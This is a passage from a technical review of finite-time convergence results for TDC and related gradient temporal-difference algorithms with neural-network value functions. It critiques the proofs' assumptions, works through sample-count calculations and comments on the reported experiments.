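Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, give finite-time bounds for Markovian noise, but they project the slow variable onto a bounded region. One of their extensions also projects the fast variable, so it needs no separate assumption about that variable's size. Their setting is harder than Wang and colleagues' in one respect, because the slow variable may change the transition probabilities of the data. This happens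 when a learner collects data with the policy it is improving, whereas TDC's behaviour policy stays fixed.

Singh and colleagues require only that the updates change at a bounded rate while the fast variable is bounded, a condition that a quadratic term can meet. Their tracking bound requires contraction only in the fast variable. To prove that the slow variable converges, they also assume an error measure that falls by a guaranteed amount over every fixed stretch of time until it reaches zero. The MSPBE cannot serve as that measure if it has a local minimum above zero, because gradient descent stops if it reaches that minimum.

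## What conditions does the proof need, and do neural networks meet them?

The bound requires rewards between 0 and some maximum $r_{\max}$, plus four assumptions about the value function and the data. An ordinary neural network, whatever its size, violates the assumptions about the value function somewhere in its parameter space, although Wang and colleagues suggest that a suitable choice of network meets them. Two changes to the algorithm would restore the bound, but for a slightly different objective.

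The assumptions are:

- Boundedness and smoothness: for every state and every $\theta$ in $\mathbb{R}^N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $|V_\theta(s)| \le C_v$, $\|\phi_\theta(s)\| \le C_\phi$ and $\|\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\| \le D_v$. The Hessian also changes by at most $L_V$ times the change in $\theta$.
- Non-singularity: the smallest eigenvalue of $A_\theta = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ is at least $\lambda_v > 0$ for every $\theta$.
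- Bounded importance ratio: $\rho \le \rho_{\max}$ for every state and action.
- Geometric ergodicity, for data from a single trajectory only: the $m\kappa^t$ bound on the distance to the stationary distribution.

Each constant has its own job in the proof:

| Constant | What it gives the proof |
|---|---|
| $C_v$ | a TD error of at most $r_{\max} + (1+\gamma)C_v$ |
| $C_\phi$ | a limit on the length of $\omega(\theta)$ and of each update |
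| $D_v$ | a limit on the curvature term and on how fast $A_\theta$ changes |
| $L_V$ | a smooth $J$, and a target $\omega(\theta)$ whose derivative changes at a bounded rate |
| $\lambda_v$ | a unique $\omega(\theta)$, and the contraction that pulls $\omega$ towards it |
| $\rho_{\max}$ | a limit on how far a single sample can move $\theta$ or $\omega$ |
| $m$, $\kappa$ | a mixing time that grows only like $\log T$ |

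### Boundedness over the whole parameter space

According to Wang and colleagues, a neural network can satisfy the boundedness and smoothness assumption if its activation function is Lipschitz and smooth, which means that its slope is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. But even a linear function, $V_\theta(s) = \theta^\top x_s$, violates the assumption. Its gradient is the fixed vector $x_s$ and its Hessian is zero, but doubling $\theta$ doubles every estimate, so no constant $C_v$ can bound the estimates. The theorem therefore excludes linear functions, for which Sutton and colleagues designed TDC. This matters little, because other proofs cover the linear case.

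For a network with one hidden layer,

$$V_\theta(s) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x_s + b_j),$$

the gradient in the hidden weights $w_j$ is $v_j\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_s + b_j)\,x_s$. The slope $\sigma'$ of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, but the output weight $v_j$ can be any number, so the gradient has no upper limit. Neither does the Hessian. A smooth activation limits how fast the output changes with the network's input. The theorem needs a limit on how fast it changes with the weights, and weights in different layers multiply each other.

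The output is easy to limit, and doing so is sensible because the true values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Passing the output through a sigmoid scaled to that range provides $C_v$ but not $C_\phi$, because the gradient can still grow with the weights. If two identical hidden units have output weights of 400 and −400, their contributions cancel and the output sigmoid is at its steepest point, where its slope before scaling is 1/4. If the hidden units are at their steepest point too, the derivative with respect to an incoming weight with input 1 is 1/4 × 400 × 1/4 = 25. With output weights of ±4,000, it is 250.

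ReLU units pose a further problem because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 when their input crosses zero. The gradient $\phi_\theta$ can therefore jump as $\theta$ changes, and the Hessian does not exist at the kink. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, is a smooth substitute.

For a smooth network with bounded inputs, a bounded parameter set would supply all the constants in this assumption. Wang and colleagues describe their assumptions as equivalent to those of Maei and colleagues, but the 2009 theorem needs good behaviour only on its bounded set $C$. The 2021 algorithm has no such set. Each update moves $\theta$ by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$, which allows a total distance of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, so nothing in the proof keeps $\theta$ in a region chosen beforehand. Adding the 2009 projection would change the result, because $\theta$ could then stop on the edge of $C$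 with a non-zero gradient.

### Where A_θ is singular

For any direction $u$ in parameter space, $u^\top A_\theta u = \mathbb{E}[(\phi^\top u)^2]$. The matrix is therefore singular exactly when moving the parameters in some direction $u$ changes none of the estimates, to first order. In the machine example, a table with one entry per state gives a diagonal $A_\theta$ with entries 0.8 and 0.2, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0.2. If the model also has a third parameter that is added to both estimates, raising it by 1 and lowering both table entries by 1 leaves the estimates unchanged, so the new $A_\theta$ is singular.

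$A_\theta$ always has zero eigenvalues when parameters outnumber states. It is a weighted sum of one rank-one matrix $\phi\phi^\top$ per state, so its rank is at most the number of states. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments on random decision processes, with 23 parameters and at most five states, at least 18 of the 23 eigenvalues are zero at every $\theta$. The same count applies to learning from a fixed data set. If a network has a million parameters and the data set contains 100,000 different states, at least 900,000 eigenvalues are zero.

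Even with more states, $A_\theta$ can be singular because networks have redundant parameters. If a hidden unit's output weight $v_j$ is zero, its incoming weights have no effect. If two hidden units compute the same function, raising one output weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its output weight does not change the network's function, so $A_\theta$ is singular at every $\theta$, however many states there are.

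In a sigmoid or tanh network with many states, singular points are the exception, but they are still hard to avoid because an output weight has to pass through zero to change sign. An example is a network with one hidden unit, $V_\theta(s) = v\tanh(wx_s)$, and two equally common states with $x_s$ equal to 1 and 2. Both states end the episode, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. With $w$ fixed at 1, $J$ approaches 0.5 as $v$ shrinks toward zero, because when $v$ is nonzero the two parameters can move the two estimates independently and the projection keeps the whole Bellman error. At $v = 0$, $w$ has no effect, so the tangent plane loses a dimension and $J$ drops to 0.19.

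An objective that jumps is not smooth, so the descent inequality no longer holds. The target $\omega(\theta)$ is a bigger problem because its component for $w$ is $3.24/v$, which is 324 at $v = 0.01$ and −324 at $v = -0.01$. No ball of fixed radius contains the target, and a slowly learning $\omega$ cannot follow it when $v$ changes sign.

### Two assumptions in conflict

Boundedness and non-singularity also conflict with each other, even without any such coincidence. Most networks end in an output bias $b$, so that $V_\theta(s) = G(b + f(s))$ for some increasing function $G$ (the identity, or a sigmoid). The derivative in $b$ is $G'(b+f(s))$. Its mean square over the states is a diagonal entry of $A_\theta$, and no diagonal entry is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue, so

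$$\mathbb{E}[G'^2] \ge \lambda_v.$$

Since $G'$ is at most $C_\phi$, its mean must be at least $\lambda_v/C_\phi$. Each increase of 1 in $b$ therefore raises the average estimate by at least $\lambda_v/C_\phi$, so the average estimate exceeds any limit $C_v$ for large enough $b$. No network of this form can satisfy both assumptions, regardless of its activation function or the number of states.

With a sigmoid output, only non-singularity fails. If $f(s)$ lies between −1 and 1 and $b = 10$, the slope is at most $1.2\times10^{-4}$, and the smallest eigenvalue is at most $1.5\times10^{-8}$. The spiral example breaks both assumptions, because $V_\theta$ grows without limit as $\theta\to\infty$ and $A_\theta$ shrinks to zero as $\theta\to-\infty$.

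The two assumptions can still hold together. For example, suppose two equally common states have estimates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Both estimates stay between −1 and 1, and $A_\theta$ is $\tfrac12(\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta) = \tfrac12$ for every $\theta$. The theorem therefore applies to functions like these, which oscillate as $\theta$ grows, although few people would choose them to represent values.

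A more charitable reading is that the theorem assumes $\theta$ stays, for all possible samples, in a convex region where the constants exist. The proof then works with that region's constants. This assumption is restrictive for a network, because such a region cannot contain a point where any output weight is zero.

### Repairs that work for one assumption

A simple way to bound the weights is to write each one as $B\tanh(u)$ and let the algorithm learn $u$. For a smooth network with bounded inputs, this meets the boundedness and smoothness assumption for every $u$. It doesn't help with non-singularity, because the slope of tanh approaches zero as $|u|$ grows, and so does the smallest eigenvalue.

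Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Takeru Miyato and colleagues on spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value to keep the output from changing too fast with the input. But multiplying the raw matrix by 2 then has no effect on the output, so $A_\theta$ is singular at every $\theta$ if the raw weights are the parameters. Halving the raw matrix also doubles the gradient, so no constant $C_\phi$ can bound the gradient when the raw matrix is near zero.

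Adding a small multiple of the identity to $A_\theta$ is more promising. With $g = \mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$ as before and some $\mu > 0$, replace the objective by

$$J_\mu(\theta) = g^\top(A_\theta + \mu I)^{-1}g.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix is at least $\mu$ everywhere. Repeating the derivation of $\nabla J$ shows that TDC needs just one extra term in each line:

$$
\begin{aligned}
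\omega &\leftarrow \omega + \beta\,\big((\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\phi - \mu\omega\big),\\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\rho\delta\,\phi - \gamma\rho\,\phi'(\phi^\top\omega) - h - \mu\omega\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof by Wang and colleagues then holds with $\mu$ in place of $\lambda_v$. If the weights also have the form $B\tanh(u)$, a smooth network meets every remaining requirement on the value function. The expected squared gradient of $J_\mu$ with respect to $u$ is then $O(1/\sqrt T)$ for i.i.d. samples.

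The new objective is zero at the same points as $J$, the TD fixed points. Elsewhere it discounts errors that the network can barely express. The contribution of an error along an eigenvector of $A_\theta$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. With $\mu = 0.01$, this factor is 99% for $\lambda = 1$ and 1% for $\lambda = 0.0001$. A small gradient is also less informative than before, because it can simply mean that the weights have reached their limits. A small $\mu$, like a small $\lambda_v$, makes the constants in the bound large.

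In 2020, Sina Ghiassian and colleagues proposed a similar algorithm, TDRC (TD with regularised corrections), which adds the penalty to the $\omega$ update. According to *R-GTD* (Na and Lee, 2026), the $\theta$ update has no matching term. The average $\theta$ update therefore differs from $-\tfrac12\nabla J_\mu$ by $\mu\omega$, so the argument above does not cover TDRC.

### What R-GTD proves about the singular case

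Na and Lee's own algorithm, R-GTD (regularised gradient TD), comes with a convergence proof for "singular regimes", which sounds like the missing piece. The singular matrix in their analysis is a different one. They study linear functions, for which the average TD update is $M\theta + r_\phi$, with

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\phi(\gamma\phi' - \phi)^\top\big], \qquad r_\phi = \mathbb{E}[\rho r\phi].$$

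The proof allows $M$ to be singular, in which case $J$ is flat along some direction and has many minima. It assumes that the features are linearly independent, which makes $A_\theta$ invertible.

R-GTD adds a penalty on the size of the estimates. In the notation used here it minimises

$$J(\theta) + \tfrac1c\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s)^2\big],$$

where a larger $c$ means a weaker penalty. Because $A_\theta$ is invertible, this objective has a single minimum for every finite $c > 0$. Na and Lee prove that the algorithm, which updates three weight vectors with one shrinking step size, converges to this minimum with probability one when samples are independent. They give no rate.

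The penalty introduces a bias of order $1/c$. If $M$ is invertible, the R-GTD solution differs from the TD fixed point by a fixed vector divided by $c$, plus terms of order $1/c^2$. If $M$ is singular, the solution lies within order $1/c$ of the set of minima of $J$. As $c$ grows it approaches the minimum with the smallest mean squared estimate. (Na and Lee describe this limit as the minimum at right angles to the flat direction. In general that is a different point, as one can check by rescaling a feature in their three-state example.)

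The same example shows that a unique solution can be far from the true values. The states have equal weight, the rewards are 1, 5 and 5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From every state the process moves to the three states with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The true values are 40, 44 and 44, and the estimates have the form $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The minima of $J$ form the line $\theta_2 = \theta_1 + 4$, where $J$ is 14.2. Since $J$ never reaches zero, there is no TD fixed point. The best fit to the true values, with estimates of about 27, 31 and 57, lies on this line. As $c$ goes to 0, the R-GTD solution approaches a different point on the line, with estimates −2, 2 and 0. With $c = 1$, which Na and Lee suggest as a starting value, the estimates are −1, 1 and 0.

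Their main experiment has a similar weakness. They generated a random problem with 100 states, 10 features and an almost exactly singular $M$, and started $\theta$ with a large error along the flat direction. Averaged over 30 runs, the final distance from the best-fitting parameters was 29 for R-GTD with $c = 1$, 211 for GTD2 and 219 for TDRC. But the average GTD2 update has no component along the flat direction, so it cannot remove such an error, while a penalty that shrinks the estimates will remove it. On an ordinary random problem, the errors were 0.11 for R-GTD and 0.25 for GTD2, which is better evidence that the penalty does little damage.

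R-GTD does not fix the singularity of $A_\theta$ for neural networks. The matrix is singular because different parameter vectors can produce the same estimates. R-GTD's penalty depends only on the estimates, so it is the same for all of those vectors. Na and Lee leave non-linear functions and finite-time bounds to future work.

### How large importance ratios get

The ratio is bounded if the behaviour policy takes every action that the target policy might take with a probability that is not too small. For the coin-tossing operator, $\rho_{\max}$ is 2. It is closer to 1 if the behaviour policy follows a deterministic target policy but picks one of four actions at random 20% of the time. The behaviour policy then takes the target's action with probability 0.85, so the ratio for that action is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Na and Lee's experiment on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, uses roughly this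 arrangement.

The ratio becomes large where the two policies disagree. If the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes only by chance, with probability 0.05, the ratio is 20. If the behaviour policy instead chooses randomly among 18 actions 1% of the time, the ratio is 1,800. Such disagreements are normal when the target policy is meant to improve on the one that collected the data.

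With continuous actions, the ratio can be unbounded, as happens in one tail when both policies draw from normal distributions with the same spread but different means. A wider behaviour policy gives the ratio an upper limit. When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for the target policy and 2 for the behaviour policy, the ratio never exceeds 2.36. But for a robot with ten independent joints, the ratio is the product of ten such ratios, and the limit rises to about 5,400.

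TDC at least uses only the current action's ratio. Methods that reweight whole trajectories multiply the ratios over time, so ten successive ratios of 2 become 1,024.

Quantities that depend only on averages, such as the smoothness constant of $J$, do not contain $\rho_{\max}$, because $\rho$ averages to 1 in every state. For the same reason, the clipping radius $R_\omega$ does not need the factor of $\rho_{\max}$ that Wang and colleagues include when they state the algorithm. Their appendix shows that $\omega(\theta)$ stays within a radius without that factor. The constants for single samples do contain $\rho_{\max}$. Even with the smaller radius, the part of the i.i.d. bound that comes from the tracking error can grow like $\rho_{\max}^4$, so raising $\rho_{\max}$ from 2 to 20 can multiply that part by 10,000.

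This is pessimistic, because the noise depends on the average of $\rho^2$, not its maximum. If the target always takes an action with behaviour probability 0.05, the maximum of $\rho^2$ is 400 but its average is 20. Capping the ratios would reduce the noise further, but the capped ratios would no longer average to 1, and the update would no longer follow the gradient of $J$.

### Ergodicity of which policy?

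Wang and colleagues state the ergodicity assumption for the target policy $\pi$, but the data come from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, and the proof compares them with the stationary distribution of $\pi_b$. The proof therefore requires the assumption for the stationary distribution of $\pi_b$, which is how Xu and Liang (2020) state it in their earlier mini-batch analysis, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Two Timescale Value-based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

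The slip affects the constants but not the rate. A ratio bounded by $\rho_{\max}$ means that the behaviour policy takes each action with at least $1/\rho_{\max}$ times the target policy's probability. So if the effect of the starting state fades under $\pi$, it also fades under $\pi_b$, but possibly much more slowly. For example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms, and at each step the target policy changes rooms with probability 1/2 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.01. The ratio is at most 50. The state distribution becomes stationary after one step under the target policy, but takes 194 steps to get within 0.01 of stationary under the behaviour policy. The bound should use the behaviour policy's mixing time.

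## How many samples does the bound ask for in a concrete case?

In a small and fairly benign example, the i.i.d. bound guarantees an expected squared gradient of 0.01 only after about $10^{23}$ samples. Wang and colleagues give formulas for their constants but no numerical example, so the figures below are a new calculation from those formulas and the i.i.d. proof.

### The constants

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that $C_v = C_\phi = D_v = 1$, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $\rho_{\max} = 2$, as for the coin-tossing operator, and $\lambda_v = 0.1$. The largest possible TD error is then $\delta_{\max} = r_{\max} + (1+\gamma)C_v = 2.9$. The other constants follow from these:

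| Constant | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $R_\omega$, the clipping radius | $\rho_{\max}C_\phi\delta_{\max}/\lambda_v$ | 58 |
| $L_\omega$, how fast the target $\omega(\theta)$ moves with $\theta$ | $2C_\phi^2D_v\delta_{\max}/\lambda_v^2 + \big((1+\gamma)C_\phi^2 + D_v\delta_{\max}\big)/\lambda_v$ | 580 + 48 = 628 |
| $L_g$, how strongly an error in $\omega$ affects the $\theta$ update | $\gamma\rho_{\max}C_\phi^2 + \rho_{\max}\delta_{\max}D_v + 2C_\phi D_vR_\omega$ | 1.8 + 5.8 + 116 = 123.6 |
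| $C_b$, the largest squared noise in the $\omega$ update | $C_\phi^2(\rho_{\max}\delta_{\max} + 29\,C_\phi)^2$ | 34.8² ≈ 1,211 |

The 29 in the last row is the greatest possible length of $\omega(\theta)$, which is $R_\omega$ without the factor $\rho_{\max}$.

### The step sizes

The feedback condition in the proof is $2L_g\sqrt r \le \tfrac12$, where $r = \alpha L_\omega/(4q)$. Rearranging gives

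$$\frac{\alpha}{q} \le \frac{1}{4L_g^2L_\omega} = \frac{1}{4\times 15{,}277\times 628} \approx 2.6\times10^{-8}.$$

Since $q$ is about $2\beta\lambda_v = 0.2\beta$, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ can be at most $5.2\times10^{-9}$, so the step size for $\theta$ must be nearly 200 million times smaller than the step size for $\omega$.

### The number of samples

Suppose $J$ starts at 1, its minimum is 0, and $\omega$ starts at zero. With $\alpha/\beta$ at its limit, the final inequality of the proof becomes approximately

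$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{16L_g^2C_b}{2\lambda_v}\,\beta + \frac{8J(\theta_0)}{T\alpha} \;\approx\; 1.48\times10^9\,\beta + \frac{1.54\times10^9}{T\beta}.$$

The omitted terms change the result by a few per cent at most. The right-hand side reaches 0.01 with the fewest samples when each term is 0.005. The first term then gives $\beta = 3.4\times10^{-12}$, and the second gives $T = 9\times10^{22}$. At a million updates per second, the run would take almost three billion years.

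The run would also fail on an ordinary computer. The step size for $\theta$ is $1.8\times10^{-20}$ and the update direction has length at most about 3,800, so each update changes $\theta$ by at most $7\times10^{-17}$. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a change that small to a number between 1 and 2 is lost to rounding, so a parameter that starts in that range would never move.

Clipping $\omega$ at 29 instead of 58 helps a little, lowering $L_g$ to 65.6 and the sample count to $7\times10^{21}$. However, the example's range for value estimates, −1 to 1, is too narrow, because rewards of up to 1 can produce true values of up to 10. Setting $C_v = 10$ to cover those values raises the largest TD error to 20 and the sample count to $6\times10^{28}$.

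### Why the constants are so large

The accuracy target accounts for only a factor of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$. Most of the rest comes from powers of $1/\lambda_v$. The radius $R_\omega$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_v$, and $L_g$ is mostly $2R_\omega$. Both $L_\omega$ and $C_b$ grow roughly like $1/\lambda_v^2$. A small $\lambda_v$ also weakens the contraction that pulls $\omega$ back to its target, which adds another factor of $1/\lambda_v$ to each term of the bound. Together, these factors make each of the two coefficients above grow like $1/\lambda_v^5$, so the sample count, which is proportional to their product, grows like $1/\lambda_v^{10}$.

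| $\lambda_v$ | $L_g$ | $L_\omega$ | Largest $\alpha/\beta$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 10.6 | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | $6\times10^{14}$ |
| 0.1 | 123.6 | 628 | $5.2\times10^{-9}$ | $9\times10^{22}$ |
| 0.01 | 1,168 | 58,480 | $6.3\times10^{-14}$ | $5\times10^{32}$ |

The number of parameters limits how large $\lambda_v$ can be. The eigenvalues of $A_\theta$ add up to $\mathbb{E}\|\phi\|^2$, which is at most $C_\phi^2$. If $C_\phi = 1$ and the value function has $N$ parameters, the smallest eigenvalue is at most $1/N$. The first row of the table therefore requires a single parameter, and the second at most ten. With 23 parameters, the largest possible $\lambda_v$ is 1/23, which gives a sample count of about $3\times10^{26}$.

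### A loose bound on a possibly fast algorithm

The theorem gives a number of samples that is always enough under its conditions, but TDC can need far fewer than $10^{23}$. The proof takes the worst value of each quantity over every $\theta$ and every sample, then multiplies these values as if they all occurred at once.

A single crude estimate can add several orders of magnitude to the sample count, as the bound on the length of $\omega(\theta)$ shows. Since $J(\theta) = \omega(\theta)^\top A_\theta\,\omega(\theta)$ is at least $\lambda_v\|\omega(\theta)\|^2$, $\omega(\theta)$ is no longer than $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, wherever $J$ is at most 1, but the proof uses a bound of 29. If $J$ stayed below 1 and the algorithm clipped $\omega$ at 3.2, the same calculation would give about $2\times10^{17}$ samples, roughly 500,000 times fewer. That is still far too many to be practical, and it is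 not a proven bound, because noise can push $J$ above its starting value.

The constants are large even for ordinary SGD, where the algorithm would use the exact $\omega(\theta)$ at every step and have no tracking error. With $L_V = 1$, the worst-case formulas give a smoothness constant of about 81,000 for $J$ and a maximum update length of about 1,070. The standard SGD bound then gives $7\times10^{15}$ samples. Learning $\omega$ multiplies the number of samples needed for the guarantee by about ten million but doesn't change the rate.

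A better proof could not remove the remaining $10^{15}$ if it used only smoothness and bounded noise. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for some smooth functions, any algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ noisy gradients to reach a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$. *Random Scaling and Momentum for Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization* (2024) quotes this bound as the product of the starting gap, the noise variance, the smoothness constant and $\varepsilon^{-4}$. For a norm of 0.1 (a squared norm of 0.01), the figures above give about $4\times10^{15}$. However, those functions are built to be as hard as possible, and nothing suggests that the MSPBE of a typical network resembles them. A realistic estimate would have to use some further property of the problem.

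Sample-complexity bounds in reinforcement learning are often poor predictors of how many samples an algorithm needs in practice. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) compares several bounds with the number of samples that two popular deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed on a collection of decision processes. Bounds based on the "effective horizon", roughly how far ahead an agent must search to find a good action, tracked the measured numbers much better than the other bounds. They predicted one algorithm's sample complexity about as well as the other algorithm's results did. The comparison concerns learning to act rather than evaluating a fixed policy, but it gives a reason to measure TDC's speed instead of relying on a theoretical bound.

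### The Garnet experiments

Wang and colleagues ran TDC on problems small enough for them to compute the gradient of $J$. Two were Garnet problems, randomly generated decision processes that researchers use as generic tests, one with five states and the other with three. The value function was a sigmoid network with 23 parameters, the discount factor was 0.95, and the step sizes were constant at $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Over 40 trajectories, the squared gradient fell towards zero on both problems.

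These tests are very small, even for this literature. The Garnet problem that Xu and colleagues used for linear TDC had 500 states, 20 actions and 50 possible next states for each state-action pair.

The theorem also does not cover the runs. Their ratio $\alpha/\beta$ was 0.2, about 40 million times the limit in the worked example. No positive ratio would have qualified, because 23 parameters on five states make $A_\theta$ singular, so $\lambda_v$ is zero and the formulas for $R_\omega$ and $L_\omega$ give infinity. Still, the experiments suggest that TDC tolerates much larger step sizes than the proof allows.

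Other experiments also used step-size ratios far below the one in the worked example. In *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections*, Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020) write the second step size as a multiple of the first and note that theory suggests a multiple above 1. In the worked example, it would have to be about 200 million. Their own algorithm, TDRC, uses the same step size for both weight vectors and performed well across their tests, although its penalty on $\omega$ makes it a different method from TDC. In the noiseless spiral run by Maei and colleagues, $\theta$ had the larger step size, so the multiple was below 1.

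The gradient can become small without the value estimates becoming accurate. With 23 parameters and five states, the five gradient vectors $\phi_\theta(s)$ will usually be linearly independent. The tangent plane then contains every possible set of five values, so the projection removes nothing and $J$ is the mean-square Bellman error. ($A_\theta$ is not invertible, but $J$ is still well defined as a projected error.) Where these vectors are independent, the gradient of $J$ is zero only if the estimates are exactly right. A small gradient therefore means either that the estimates are nearly correct or that the network's slopes have become so small that changing $\theta$ hardly changes the estimates.

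The second explanation is worth taking seriously because Wang and colleagues report that the variance of the updates also fell to zero, which would not normally be expected with constant step sizes and random transitions. Even with perfect estimates, the TD error on a single transition is usually not zero, because the next state may be better or worse than average, so the update $\rho\delta\phi$ keeps fluctuating. It stops fluctuating if $\phi$ goes to zero, which happens when a sigmoid unit saturates, meaning that its input is so large that its output barely changes with it. Saturation would be unsurprising if the network's output passed through a sigmoid, because with a discount factor of 0.95, rewards averaging 0.5 give true values of about 10, and a sigmoid cannot exceed 1.

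Comparing $V_\theta$ with the true values would have settled the question, but the experiments did not measure value error. For five states, finding the true values only requires solving five linear equations.

### The two spirals

The other two experiments used variants of the spiral example with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the gradient again fell towards zero. The theorem still does not apply, because value functions of this spiral form break both the boundedness and the non-singularity assumptions. There is only one parameter, so the problem here is not having more parameters than states.

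Ordinary TD does not diverge on these variants, so a more informative experiment would have used the original vectors and plotted TD alongside TDC, with sampled transitions instead of the exact averages used in the 2009 run. The plots also omit the value error, even though the true values are all zero and the estimates are therefore the error.

None of the four experiments tests the $1/\sqrt T$ rate either, and Wang and colleagues did not fit a rate to their results. A single curve at fixed step sizes cannot test it. A test would need, say, runs of $10^4$, $10^6$ and $10^8$ samples, with both step sizes ten times smaller each time, and the squared gradient averaged over each whole run. If the bound's rate holds in practice, that average should fall about tenfold from one run length to the next. A faster fall would mean that the bound is loose in its rate as well as its constants, at least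 on that problem.

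## Do other algorithms or analyses give a stronger guarantee?

For the same objective and independent samples, variance reduction lowers the sample complexity from order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected squared gradient norm. Even faster rates exist, but they require a linear value function or a single solution that attracts the updates from every starting point, and neural networks generally meet neither condition.

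Three other papers give rates for the non-linear MSPBE. Xu and Liang analyse TDC with a batch of samples per update. *Single-Timescale Stochastic Nonconvex-Concave Optimization for Smooth Nonlinear TD Learning* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Variance Reduced Policy Evaluation with Smooth Function Approximation* (Wai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) both rewrite the objective as a min-max problem. The first uses a new sample for every update, while the second reuses a fixed data set of $m$ transitions. For comparison, the table also includes linear TDC and Siddharth Chandak's *$O(1/k)$ Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*.

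In the table, $\varepsilon$ always bounds an expected squared quantity, and all constants are left out.

| Result | Value function | Data | Samples per update | What becomes small | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDC, Wang and colleagues | smooth non-linear | off-policy, i.i.d. | 1 | squared gradient of $J$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| TDC, Wang and colleagues | smooth non-linear | one off-policy trajectory | 1 | squared gradient of $J$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ |
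| Mini-batch TDC, Xu and Liang | smooth non-linear | one on-policy trajectory | order $1/\varepsilon$ | squared gradient of $J$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Momentum, Qiu and colleagues | smooth non-linear | on-policy, i.i.d. | 1 | squared gradient and tracking error | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Variance reduction, Qiu and colleagues | smooth non-linear | on-policy, i.i.d. | 1 | squared gradient and tracking error | $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ |
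| Variance reduction, Wai and colleagues | smooth non-linear | $m$ stored on-policy transitions | reuses stored ones | squared gradient of the data set's own MSPBE | $m/\varepsilon$ gradient evaluations |
| Mini-batch TDC, Xu and Liang | linear | one off-policy trajectory | order $1/\varepsilon$ | squared distance to the solution | $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| General two time-scale method, Chandak | any with a contraction property | noise with mean zero given the past | 1 | squared distance to the solution | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ |

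Qiu and colleagues state their results, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$, for the unsquared norm. Their proofs bound the squared quantities first, so converting between the squared and unsquared forms is exact.

### The objective as a min-max problem

For a positive definite matrix $A$ and a vector $g$, completing the square gives

$$2g^\top\omega - \omega^\top A\,\omega = g^\top A^{-1}g - (\omega - A^{-1}g)^\top A\,(\omega - A^{-1}g).$$

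The term after the last minus sign is never negative and is zero at $\omega = A^{-1}g$, so the maximum of the left-hand side is $g^\top A^{-1}g$. For example, with $A = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, $2\omega - 0.5\omega^2$ reaches its maximum of $1/0.5 = 2$ at $\omega = 2$.

Now let $A$ be $A_\theta$ and let $g$ be $\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$. The maximum is then the MSPBE:

$$J(\theta) = \max_\omega L(\theta,\omega), \qquad L(\theta,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[2\rho\delta\,\phi^\top\omega - (\phi^\top\omega)^2\big].$$

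Minimising $J$ thus means finding the $\theta$ that minimises the maximum of $L$ over $\omega$. (The papers derive the same formula, up to a factor of 1/2, from Fenchel duality.) The advantage of $L$ is that a single transition gives unbiased estimates of its gradients in both $\theta$ and $\omega$, because $L$ is a plain average over transitions, with no inverse matrix or product of averages.

Half the gradient of $L$ in $\omega$ is $\mathbb{E}[(\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\phi]$, the average $\omega$ update of TDC. Minus half the gradient in $\theta$ is

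$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\phi - \gamma\phi')(\phi^\top\omega)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega\big],$$

which is the average $\theta$ update of GTD2. Stepping down in $\theta$ and up in $\omega$, one sample at a time, is therefore the GTD2 algorithm. Theorems about min-max problems apply to GTD2 and its variants, and not directly to TDC.

$L$ is a concave quadratic in $\omega$, and its curvature comes from $A_\theta$. The proofs need this curvature to stay above a positive constant, so they need the same non-singularity assumption as Wang and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues and Wai and colleagues both assume that $A_\theta$ is invertible for every permitted $\theta$. $L$ is generally non-convex in $\theta$ because $V_\theta$ is non-linear.

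### Batches instead of small steps

Xu and Liang keep both step sizes constant, whatever the target accuracy, and average each update over $M$ consecutive transitions of one trajectory. After $T$ updates their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{8\big(J(\theta_0)-\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)]\big)}{\alpha T} + \frac{B_1\|z_0\|^2}{T} + \frac{B_2}{M}$$

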